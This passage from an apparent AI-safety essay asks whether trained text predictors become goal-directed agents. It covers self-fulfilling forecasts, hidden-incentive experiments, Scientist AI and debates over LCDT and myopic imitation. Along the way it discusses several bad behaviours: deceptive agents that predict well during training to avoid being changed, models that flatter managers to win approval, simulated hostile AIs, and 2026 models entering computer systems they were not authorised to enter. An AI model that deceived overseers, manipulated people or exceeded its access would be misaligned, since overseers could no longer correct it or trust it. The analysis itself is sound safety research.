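- The predictor reproduces agents that appear in its data, and somebody acts on what they write.
- The predictor learns an internal search because searching helps it predict, and the search has an objective of its own.
- The predictions influence the events they are about, and training rewards the predictor for that influence.

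A predictor that reproduces the behavior of agents need not be an agent. Training makes it one only if it runs a search whose objective controls its outputs, or if it is rewarded for having influence.

### Simulating an agent

The simulator view, associated with the pseudonymous researcher Janus, holds that a language model learns to simulate the processes that produced its training text. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes this view as treating the trained model as distinct from the training process, so the model need not share the training objective. The same model can continue a tyrant's speech and then a nurse's diary, but it does not have either writer's aims.

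*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process in which events lead people to write things, the writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects it. A prompt serves as evidence that some text exists, and the model predicts what would come with it. Suppose the prompt includes a report that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area may infer that there was an earthquake.

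Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a predictor is myopic, meaning it doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They worry most about that exception. If a prompt makes it likely that a hostile AI system wrote the text, an accurate predictor will write what that system would write. A user who carries out the resulting plan may do as much harm as if the predictor had intended the harm.

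For this reason, menacing text is weak evidence that a predictor has aims. A consistent departure from accurate prediction towards some outcome would be better evidence. Suppose that in stories like the one in the prompt, the character lies 60% of the time and confesses 40%. A predictor that gives those probabilities has an average log loss, the usual training penalty, of 0.67. One that gives lying a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.98. Training on such stories would correct that departure, but it can't correct one that appears only in situations missing from the data.

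### An internal search

Predicting a grandmaster's next move is easier for a model that can search for good moves. A model trained on chess commentaries might contain a search with the objective of making White win. It would still be a predictor if it used the result only to predict White's moves, and ignored it when White was a beginner. It would have learned agency if the objective of such a search came to control its outputs in general.

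Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that pursues a stand-in for accuracy such as grammatical sentences, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Low training loss rules out some of these more easily than others. An agent that cared only about grammar would correct a careless author's spelling mistakes, and training would penalise it. An agent that cared about long-run accuracy would make exactly the right predictions on recorded text, because nothing it does can alter the recording. It would behave differently only once its outputs could affect what it had to predict next. A deceptive agent might also predict well during training, to avoid being changed.

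Hubinger and colleagues still consider prediction the most promising objective to train for because it is so simple, and they think a model is more likely to adopt it than a complicated goal. This is an argument about what training tends to find, and they do not yet support it with measurements of a trained model.

### A forecast that comes true because someone published it

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), Abram Demski imagined a company whose machine predicts whatever its users ask about. An intern worries that several different forecasts might each come true if the company published them, so the machine would have to pick one. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine towards what it should have said about past events, which is different from planning. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events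 that the other traders didn't expect. Demski did not endorse any one character, and their disagreement depends on how training assigns credit.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. An example with invented numbers shows why a predictor can arrive at one without aiming for it. A forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and 30% of such banks fail. If it is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and 95% fail. Forecasts of 30% and 95% are therefore both accurate.

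| Published forecast | Banks that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose developers repeatedly adjust the forecast towards the failure rate they just observed. A forecaster that starts at 40% will settle at 30%, and one that starts at 60% will settle at 95%. In both cases, the outcome is consistent with the forecast, but the developers never compare the two rows of the table, so the smaller error in the second row doesn't affect where the forecaster ends up.

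If a forecaster's predictions could affect whether banks fail, and it chose them to minimize its error, it would publish a 95% chance of failure even if it had started at 30%, because an outcome that nearly always happens is easier to predict. For every 100 banks, 65 more would fail than at 30%. The forecasts would look very accurate, so checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal that the forecaster had steered the outcomes.

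Developers can sometimes detect steering by comparing a forecaster's published forecasts with the results. Suppose that the chance that a concert sells out is 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 80%, which has an average squared error of 0.16. Repeatedly adjusting the forecast to match the resulting chance leads there from any starting point: a forecast of 0% becomes 40%, then 60%, 70% and 75%. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimize this error would instead publish 100%. The concert would then sell out 90% of the time, and the error would be 0.10. This forecaster is deliberately overconfident, in the direction that makes its forecast come true. The results would reveal this because only 90% of the concerts it gave a 100% chance would sell out, whereas an honest forecaster's 80% forecasts would match the results.

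Some forecasts make themselves false. If drivers avoid any road with a forecast of heavy traffic, forecasting a jam empties the road and forecasting a clear road fills it. A predictor that repeatedly adjusts its forecast may then cycle through the same forecasts without settling on one.

Forecasts can also influence people's choices. *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical predictor that watches an AI laboratory through a camera, while the laboratory's researchers use its predictions to make research and hiring decisions. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* analyses an expert who forecasts the result of each of a decision-maker's options. An expert rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to push the decision-maker towards the more predictable option.

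Suppose that one project succeeds half the time and another only 5% of the time. An honest expert's average squared error is 0.25 if the decision-maker picks the better project and 0.05 if they pick the worse one. The expert can therefore gain by claiming the better project is certain to fail. The decision-maker then avoids it, so nobody finds out the claim was false. Hudson shows that making experts compete in a zero-sum contest removes this incentive. An outcome that is easy to predict helps all of them equally, so it improves nobody's relative score.

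### Why fixed data give no credit for influence

Next-word training on a fixed collection of text doesn't give the model the influence over outcomes that makes these forecasters steer. The text already exists when training begins, and nobody changes it in response to the model's predictions. The model assigns probabilities to the next word, and the training program compares them with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model slightly to make that word more likely next time.

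The model can't make its task easier within a document either. After it predicts the third word, the training program gives it the real third word, whatever it predicted, so a strange prediction can't lead to a simpler fourth word. Training does adjust the model's internal calculations at the third word to help it predict later words, but that only improves how it processes the text.

Suppose the bank forecaster learned only from an archive in which 30% of banks failed. A version that gave every bank a 95% chance of failure would have a larger error on the archive, and training would correct it. Publishing the 95% forecast would have made real banks easier to predict, but the error calculation wouldn't include that effect. This is a strong reason to doubt that next-word training directly rewards influence.

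The argument from fixed data is less conclusive about what a model does after training. If the model contained an internal search that happened to optimize for long-run accuracy, training would have neither rewarded nor penalized it for exerting influence, because it had no opportunity to exert any. The argument therefore rules out a direct incentive but leaves open which model training will find among those that fit the data.

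### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when a learner's outputs change its later data. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it. They designed two very small tests in which a learner could do better by changing its task, and checked which training methods revealed that incentive.

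In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best guess for each on its own is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but reduces the other's to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

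The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Reward this round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round, but always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's discount rate to zero, so a really myopic learner should defect.

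Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Adding population-based training changed the results, even though the measure of performance and the zero discount rate stayed the same. This method trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, making distorted guesses in the first and cooperating in the second.

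One cause was that selection depended on rewards over a longer period than the individual learners considered. A learner that switches to defecting gains ½ for one round, then gets −½ a round while steady cooperators get 0. Selection soon favours the cooperators, although no learner took later rewards into account. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer training loop, the non-myopic behaviour appeared only if that loop summed rewards over more than one step.

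Another cause required no outer loop. In Q-learning, a learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. It can therefore credit cooperation with a reward that came from the previous move. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. However, the researchers had set the starting conditions to make this possible, including a false memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those conditions, the learner always learned to defect.

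Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different one. It reduced failures almost to the ordinary level in both tests. However, with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were of one type. Recommenders trained this way caused more drift than ordinarily trained ones only when they were over 60%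 accurate, and less accurate ones caused less. Context swapping didn't help here.

Users drift in this simulation under any training method because the researchers built it that way. The experiment therefore shows that selection can increase such drift, not that drift occurs on real platforms. It also doesn't show learners planning to influence anyone. In the number-guessing test, the learner had only two adjustable numbers, so it could not have represented the effects of its guesses. The process that selected learners did respond to those effects. *Discovering Agents* describes a similar case, in which agency belongs to a thermostat together with its designers.

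If developers release several versions of a language model and keep the one whose predictions turn out best, they have added an outer loop around the training run, like the one that caused the failures.

### Closing the loop between output and training

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the passive predictor may be a temporary stage. They start from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and can reduce its errors by either correcting the prediction or changing the world to match it. Kulveit explained to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that a person who predicts holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup.

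Kulveit and colleagues regard a language model's outputs as actions already, since they appear on web pages, other software uses them, and people follow the plans they contain. In their view, models lack a fast route from those effects back into training. They expected developers to provide one in any of three ways, each creating a tighter feedback loop than the last. New models could train on web text that older models had written, developers could fine-tune a model on its own conversations with users, or the model could learn continuously while in use. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, without anyone intending it.

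They illustrate the point about self-awareness with a person who is connected to dozens of security cameras and has to work out which one shows their own body. Knowing their hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be much quicker. A model that could see the results of its own outputs would have a similar advantage. This part of the argument is plausible, since a model can't easily learn which effects are its own from data that don't include any of its effects.

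A closed loop isn't enough to produce the predicted drive to change the world. The bank forecaster that developers keep adjusting to observed failures is already in a closed loop, and it doesn't steer toward a particular outcome. Its forecast may get stuck at 95%, which is bad for banks, but it would get stuck at 30% just as readily. Active inference needs an additional ingredient to explain what people want. Kulveit told Filan that evolution supplies "fixed priors", such as an expectation of normal body temperature. A cold person can't revise that expectation, so they have to put on a sweater. A predictor whose developers correct every wrong expectation has no such fixed priors.

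But developers can add the missing incentive without noticing, even if every training step only predicts text. Suppose a model sends managers flattering reports half the time and plain ones the other half, and managers approve 80% of the flattering reports and 30% of the plain ones. If developers keep only the conversations that ended in approval and train the next model to imitate them, 73% of the reports they keep are flattering. A second round raises the share to 88%, and a third to 95%. Filtering the data has rewarded influence on managers, although no one used reinforcement learning.

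The resulting model might flatter purely out of habit. In that case, if managers began to dislike flattery, the model would keep flattering them until developers had collected and filtered new conversations. Neither the active inference argument nor Krueger and colleagues' small learners show whether filtering at a large scale would also produce a model that works out what each manager responds to, because that depends on how training generalises.

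### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a predictor in a way that closes off these routes. Their design, Scientist AI, first appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which suggested a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since developed the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

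The design deals with simulated agents by changing the data. Ordinary training teaches a model to continue what people write, including their threats and flattery. Before training Scientist AI, developers would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. The predictor then has to estimate from all the evidence whether the Earth is flat. Users would ask for the probability that a statement is true, not for what someone would say next, so the predictor would be less likely to imitate a person. Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also assume, subject to testing, that the predictor will use the factual form correctly on subjects where most of the data are opinions.

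The rule against rewarding influence, called consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what the predictor's answers cause in the world. It rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after release. Selecting versions this way caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Developers may record the effects of an answer and use them as data for a later training run, but they may not use them to reward the predictor that gave the answer.

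LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. The footballer can be right by predicting a loss and playing badly. The proposed solution separates the forecast from the decision to publish it. In the bank example, developers would ask how likely the bank is to fail if they published a forecast of 30%, and if they published one of 95%. The right answers are 30% and 95%, and the predictor gains nothing by preferring either. A rule that people have written and can inspect then selects which forecast to publish, such as the one that makes the bank less likely to fail. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

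Fornasiere and colleagues don't consider a model of human text goal-directed, but they use "goal-directed" to cover more than learned agency. They say that a classifier has a preference if its developers weight errors on one class twice as heavily. If an event happens 30% of the time, doubling the penalty for errors when it occurs would raise the best-scoring forecast from 30% to 46%. That forecaster would be biased, but it wouldn't be choosing 46% to bring about any outcome.

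Nothing in these rules directly prevents an internal search with its own objective. Bengio and colleagues answer that concern with a probability argument. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors, for example by repeatedly underestimating the danger of each step in a plan. Among all the predictors with a given training loss, very few would make exactly those errors. Training that never sees the consequences has no direct reason to find them. Their theorem says that

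P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

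The theorem is sound, but most of the dispute is about the size of C. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because any link between dangerous behaviour and training loss would be accidental. A critic could reply that the link might be systematic. If internal search is an efficient way to predict, training will favour predictors that contain it, and dangerous predictors may be far more common among these than among predictors in general. Bengio and colleagues reply that even an internal optimiser would have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which raises its loss. That reply is stronger for a predictor whose errors show up in the training data than for one that errs only on a few rare questions.

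They also say the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Until LawZero has run those experiments, Scientist AI is evidence that researchers can state conditions under which a predictor should stay a predictor, but not that a large trained model meets them.

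### What deployed systems can show

Frontier models now work on their own for hours at a time, and in 2026 several of them got into computer systems they weren't authorised to enter. Their developers first trained them to predict text, then trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, and ran them inside programs that let them use tools and see what happened. Any of these could explain the behaviour, so it doesn't prove that prediction produces agents.

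Bengio and colleagues think that imitating people plausibly teaches a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing evaluators makes the problem worse. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or the surrounding software can each easily make a text predictor goal-directed. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still best described as a predictor. Williams and colleagues trained models on user ratings and showed that such rewards can quickly teach a model to manipulate people, but their results are little evidence of what next-word training alone would have done.

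Comparing two copies of the same model would be more informative. Developers would train one copy only to predict text and give the other its usual further training, then run both with the same tools and tasks. If only the further-trained copy pursued outcomes that nobody had asked for, next-word training alone would be an unlikely cause. If both did, developers would still have to rule out that the text-only copy was simulating a character, because such a model will simulate whatever character the prompt suggests.

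Researchers could distinguish a simulator from a model with an aim of its own by varying the character. The prompt could introduce the writer as an ambitious salesman in some runs and as a cautious clerk in others. A simulator should flatter the manager as the salesman and send a plain report as the clerk. A model with its own aim should push towards the same result in both roles, perhaps by different means. Even then, the text-only copy would need training data without transcripts of AI agents at work. Text collected from the web in 2026 contains many such transcripts, and a model could learn from them to play an agent that breaks into computers, just as it learned to play the salesman.

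## The cost of specifying an agent, and whether the rule leaves enough capability

Training is unlikely to produce LCDT by accident, so anyone who wants a trained system to follow it needs to know how hard the rule is to specify. One measure is the length of the rule's shortest description. If training favours models with shorter descriptions, an assumption called the simplicity prior, then each extra thing a rule must specify makes training less likely to find it. The main extra thing LCDT must specify is the concept of an agent.

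Three months after the LCDT post, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), outlined a plan in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. Developers would first identify a simple kind of system that can do powerful work but never has a reason to deceive. They would then steer training towards it early, before the model is capable of deception, and use inspection tools to keep the model there. In the comments, he argued that LCDT reduces the complexity of specifying myopia to the complexity of specifying agency. He also called LCDT less natural than he would like, because it requires "paying a bunch of bits of complexity" to specify what an agent is. He didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT.

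These remarks are consistent because the reduction only sets an upper limit:

length(myopia) ≤ length(agent) + length(the rest of LCDT)

A description that specifies an agent needs to be only a little longer to specify one form of myopia. This sets an upper limit on how long a definition of myopia must be, but the limit could be high, and Hubinger suspected that some other definition would be much shorter.

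### A pointer or a definition

The number of bits the rule needs to specify an agent depends on whether the system's model of the world already contains the concept. If it does, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, the rule only has to point to it. Otherwise the rule has to define it. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an algorithm's probability, so k extra bits make it 2ᵏ times less likely. The figures below illustrate the scale and don't come from measurements of any network. The 500 bits in the last row are invented.

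| What the rule must include | Extra bits | Times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| A pointer to a concept that accounts for one in 1,000 of the model's internal references | 10 | 1,000 |
| A pointer to one of a million equally common concepts | 20 | 1 million |
| A pointer to one of a trillion equally common concepts | 40 | 1 trillion |
| A definition from scratch | 500 | 10¹⁵⁰ |

Even with the short pointer, LCDT isn't the likely result of training. LCDT is CDT plus an instruction to cut certain arrows, so CDT with the same utility has a shorter description. If both fit the training data equally well, a 20-bit pointer alone puts LCDT at a disadvantage of a million to one. Developers would need data that distinguish the two rules, or some other way to steer training. Hubinger's plan allows for this. He told one commenter that training didn't have to find myopia by default, and that myopia only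 had to be simple enough for the later steps to work.

A short pointer may also select the wrong concept. Suppose a model refers to "named person" eight times as often as "agent". The pointer to "named person" is then 3 bits shorter, so its prior probability is eight times as high. If every agent in the training data was a named person, both pointers fit the data equally well. A system with the shorter pointer would leave an AI overseer untagged, and perhaps its own later decisions too. As in the report example, training on task scores might reward the mistake.

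If a pointer led only to knowledge about how people talk, the rule would also need instructions for finding the right variables in a causal model, which would make it longer.

Engineers could avoid part of the difficulty by writing the rule themselves. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* mentions the possibility of implementing LCDT on top of a learned model that describes the world at several levels of detail. Training would then have to produce only the concept of an agent, but the engineers would have to find that concept in the model.

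### An objective that stops at the system's own output

Hubinger preferred to put the restriction in the system's objective. He described optimisers whose objective concerns only their own output across a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line between the system and the rest of the world. LCDT alters the model that the system uses to calculate consequences, whereas Hubinger's approach leaves that model accurate and keeps consequences out of the objective.

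Suppose the objective is to send the manager whichever report a particular careful analyst would have sent. If the analyst would send the plain report, that report scores 1 and the flattering one scores 0. The system may predict that flattery raises approval, but approval isn't part of its objective, so nobody needs to cut an arrow or tag an agent. If the objective were the manager's approval, the boundary would give no protection.

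Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism about AI had prompted the post, asked why such a boundary would stop a system from trying to get more computing power. Hubinger replied that the boundary alone wouldn't, but an objective about actions would. He cited Alex Turner's proof that goals no longer tend to favour gaining power when they concern histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world. A particular goal about observations could still reward the system for seeing the manager approve, so it matters that Hubinger's objective covers only the system's output.

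Specifying the boundary also takes effort. Hubinger called a boundary robust if the system keeps essentially the same concept of its action and its observations whatever further true facts it learns. A system that sends reports could treat its output as the text, the signal leaving the computer or the words on the manager's screen. If it began with the text and later switched to the words on the screen, it would have moved its boundary outwards. Hubinger thought a robust boundary was not that hard to specify, because it needs only a good model of the world at several levels of detail, which any powerful system should have anyway. He expected the effort to be manageable but did not quantify it.

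He also acknowledged that this boundary and objective leave some problems open. A system might cooperate with copies of itself because they reason alike, which he would prevent with a suitable variant of CDT. It might also act through successors or other systems it creates. To prevent that, he would draw the boundary to exclude other agents, which he described as exactly the trick that LCDT uses. This weakens the claim that the alternative is easier to specify, because drawing the boundary may still require the concept of an agent.

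### How simple is an imitator?

In *How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022), Vivek Hebbar tried to work out whether a strong simplicity prior would favour myopic systems, which imitate a human without considering consequences, over systems that behave well in training for deceptive reasons. He assumed that a trained model approximates a program, that general training has already given it a world model with reusable functions, and that training on the specific task adds an algorithm that calls them. Among algorithms that fit the data perfectly, only length then affects which one training finds.

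An imitator can be very short under these assumptions. A world model that covers people needs some function that predicts how a human responds. The imitator only has to call that function with the context, some facts about the person and the input, so it doesn't need an agent tag. If the names of the function and its three arguments take 15 bits each, a length Hebbar uses in another example, the algorithm takes 60 bits.

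Hebbar's definition of myopia doesn't mention agents either. Suppose a system drafts several reports and uses evaluators to pick the best. For the system to be myopic, every evaluator whose choice could become the final output must ignore long-term consequences. An evaluator inside the system's model of the analyst may consider those consequences, because the analyst does. The definition works only if candidate answers are clearly separate from the other information in the network, and Hebbar acknowledged that they might blend together.

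The length of a name depends on how often the model uses it. An algorithm that takes 60 bits to write out might take only about 40 if the model has a name for it, even if it is only one of the trillion most notable things. Saving 20 bits would make the algorithm about a million times more likely. Hebbar worried that describing a deceptive algorithm online could make future models more likely to adopt it, so he put the detailed comparison in a separate document that simple web crawlers wouldn't reach.

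The myopic imitators usually won. One of the two leading candidates was a straightforward imitator of humans. It seemed to have good properties but sometimes lost because it couldn't exploit flaws in the training objective. The other predicted what the training set would contain, and generalised very badly in some cases.

Accuracy can matter more than the length of any pointer. Hebbar required an imperfect algorithm to memorise a full-length correction for each of its errors. If an imitator got 100 training answers wrong and each correction took 20 bits, the corrections would add 2,000 bits. A deceptive system that got those answers right could use a much longer description of its goal and still be no longer than the imitator overall.

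These results support myopic imitation but not LCDT. Hebbar didn't analyse any algorithm that specifies a decision theory, and he wasn't sure that LCDT's kind of myopia matched the kind he studied.

### Does training favour simple models?

Hubinger's best guess in 2021 was that neural networks favour short programs, subject to a limit on running time. Hebbar cites an article in which Mingard reports empirical support for the related claim that simpler functions take up more of the space of possible network settings. A network with random settings is therefore more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.

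That evidence supports some preference for simplicity, but it doesn't justify odds such as a million to one. Hebbar noted that researchers hadn't settled which measure of simplicity applies. In addition, Mingard's measure applies to functions, or mappings from inputs to outputs, while Hebbar's argument is about the length of the program that produces the outputs. Two programs that give the same output for every input count as one function under Mingard's measure, even if only one contains an agent tag.

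Hebbar was also "quite confident" that his assumptions don't describe current deep learning systems, which seem to rely more on specialised circuits and interpolation than on compact programs. Later experiments give some support to both pictures. The markers Prakash and colleagues found work somewhat like pointers, while the unreliable circuits Punzo and colleagues found look more like special-purpose parts than one reusable concept. Neither study measured how many bits a network would need to use the concept of an agent in a decision rule, so the 20-bit pointer remains hypothetical.

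### Planning far ahead without wanting anything far ahead

A rule that training could find would still be of little use if systems that followed it couldn't do important work. Yudkowsky's example was a system that designs a molecular-scale machine capable of changing the world's situation. The machine has to produce coherent effects over hours and days. Yudkowsky argued that the work itself requires looking ahead, whatever the system looks like inside. A commenter called TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorsed. Under this law, if a plan brings about specifically chosen distant effects, something must have reasoned about those effects.

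Turner later gave a simple argument for this. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that always gets there has to depend on which road is open. A complicated plan faces many such obstacles, and the designers' attempt to shut the system down could be one of them. Anything that reliably carries out the plan must respond to all of them.

Hubinger agreed with both arguments but said they didn't concern myopia as he used the word. A system can reason about distant consequences while its only goal is to produce a particular output. For example, a system that has to match an engineer's design for a bridge may need to calculate how the steel will behave in fifty years. It selects a drawing because the engineer would have drawn it, whether or not the bridge would stand.

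TekhneMakre doubted that thinking and wanting would stay separate in this way. An imitator can be myopic in its training, because nothing rewards it for sacrificing performance now to do better later. But its objective, behaviour and reasoning all involve distant consequences, and TekhneMakre expected a system that reasons about distant consequences to start pursuing some of them by default. Hubinger agreed that this would happen by default, but not that it had to. At this stage he claimed only that a system without such aims is possible and reasonably simple to describe.

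TekhneMakre then listed three conditions for a safe imitator: it must be trying only to imitate, it must not accidentally pursue something else, and training must not lead it to scheme. Hubinger said that LCDT already meets the first two and that the third is the hardest part of his plan. TekhneMakre still found the first condition barely coherent, because a system built differently from the person it copies has to plan its own thinking, and is therefore already trying to do more than imitate. LCDT shows that a system that tries only to imitate can be defined on a causal diagram, but not that a practical one could manage its own computation. Agent-like parts inside a simulation also cause trouble for the rule when the system manages its computation.

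Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested leaving the long-range planning to people. With unlimited computing power, engineers could search all arrangements of 100 atoms in a tiny box for the best gear or logic gate, then assemble the parts themselves. The computer would have less to plan, but the search needs so much computation that the proposal is only a thought experiment.

### Copying a process that might deceive

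A commenter called dxu, arguing for Yudkowsky's position, said that a system that imitates a process faithfully also reproduces any deception the process would engage in. If it imitates too poorly to reproduce the deception, it probably also loses the strategic reasoning that made the process useful. Removing only the harmful strategies would require a filter that identifies the strategies people want, and dxu expected such a filter to be as complex as the whole alignment problem.

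This objection is also about description length. Specifying LCDT or a fixed boundary might take a few dozen bits if pointers have short descriptions, but a filter based on human values could take vastly more. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process produces deception. He said that developers should choose a process that wouldn't deceive, and didn't propose a filter. Safe processes such as HCH are too inefficient to run directly, so developers would need a system to imitate the one they chose.

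That answer depends on finding a process that is both safe and powerful. John Wentworth had anticipated that Yudkowsky would call HCH either the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but conceded that it was probably too weak. As a stronger objective, he suggested outputting the hypothesis that maximizes HCH's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If HCH gives one hypothesis a prior of 0.6 and another 0.1, but the data have a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the products are 0.012 and 0.04, so the system outputs the second. HCH supplies judgment about what is plausible, and the system can search through far more hypotheses and data than HCH could.

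dxu also asked what myopia adds if the process is already safe. Steven Byrnes offered an answer as his guess at Hubinger's view, without endorsing it. A safe process may exist only as an ideal, and developers have to train an actual network to imitate it. Myopia is meant to prevent training from adding a new danger, such as a network that deceives its developers to influence its own training.

### Imperfect copies

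Edouard Harris illustrated the dispute with Bob, a clever person whom everyone trusts. A simulation of Bob run a million times faster than normal would have a million years to think for each year that passed outside. Yudkowsky replied that developers wouldn't have an accurate copy until many years after less careful AI had ended the world. He said the imperfect copies they could make would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work, and that even an accurate copy would eventually break if used in strange enough ways.

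Hubinger agreed that this objection applies to plain imitation. Training a model to behave like Bob would probably produce a system with some other goal that happens to lead to similar behaviour. His plan requires a system whose actual goal is to match what a much-amplified Bob would do. Wentworth noted that an AI that imitates people working on alignment is at least as safe as those people, but only if the imitation is correct and the imitated people do the kind of work they would really have done.

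A later paper, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous* (2025), studies systems that imitate an expert controlling something like a machine, where actions can vary by any amount. It proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine tends to settle down after a disturbance. More complex imitators can avoid this, and so can ordinary ones if the expert's examples are varied enough. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, which chooses words from a finite list, but it shows that a low error on recorded examples can't by itself establish that a copy is safe to run for a million years.

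### Is matching easier to specify than obedience?

Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would learn imitation as its goal. The system would have to do HCH's long-term planning anyway, so acquiring HCH's long-term goals seemed more natural to him. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goal, and said the other steps of his plan were meant to prevent this. Ngo replied that those steps didn't explain why a myopic system would be easier to get than one that simply obeys people.

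Hubinger answered that developers already know how to build myopic optimisers if they don't care about performance, but don't know how to build an obedient one at any level of ability. He also cited the upper limit that LCDT puts on the complexity of myopia. Ngo asked which myopic optimisers he meant, but the thread ends without an answer. The upper limit doesn't show that myopia is simpler than obedience, because "obey humans" might also need only a few pointers if a model already understands people and obedience. Comparing them would require a complexity estimate for each.

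Joe Collman questioned whether LCDT belonged in the argument. He accepted that it removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but wrote, "I just expect it to be too broken to do anything useful." His objection is strong for systems that act among people, as in his kite example, but weaker for a system that only has to match an output.

Even if the rule leaves some capability, it might not leave enough for companies to adopt it. Quintin Pope expected AI companies to use whatever training method gives the best results, and doubted that they would give up much performance for a myopic objective. Hubinger replied that alignment is part of what counts as good results in a practical product. Pope thought that, over a wide range of abilities, extra capability would still be worth more to a company than extra alignment.

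### What experiments could settle

Ngo's question is empirical, and researchers could test it by training a model to imitate a chess player who usually plays well but mishandles a particular kind of endgame. A model that aims to match the player should reproduce the losing moves, while one that has acquired the goal of winning should correct them. The training data would need enough examples of the weakness for the model to predict it, and the test would need new positions of the same kind. An experiment showing only that imitators reason about consequences would not change either side's view, because nobody in the exchange disputed that a useful plan requires such reasoning.

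The same set-up could measure how much the restriction reduces capability. Researchers could reward one model for winning and another for matching the player, give both equal computing power, and compare how well each helps a person solve chess problems. They could also lengthen the games to see how quickly the imitator's errors grow. A model with the goal of winning could still pass these tests by copying the player's mistakes, so Hubinger's plan would still need tools for inspecting the model before it became capable of doing that.

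## Safety methods that use agent tags or do without them

Several methods try to prevent manipulation without a general rule about agents. One is Hubinger's preferred objective, which covers only the system's own output. Some of these methods require a causal model in which developers have marked what the system should not try to control. Others need no model of the people the system deals with, but they do need an overseer who can judge each step it takes.

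### Testing a graph for incentives

The recommender graph, with its decision and utility nodes, is a causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues formally define an instrumental control incentive by comparing two expected utilities. The first is the expected utility of the system's best action. The second is the expected utility of that same action if one variable took the value it would have had under a different action. If the two differ, the system has an incentive to control that variable.

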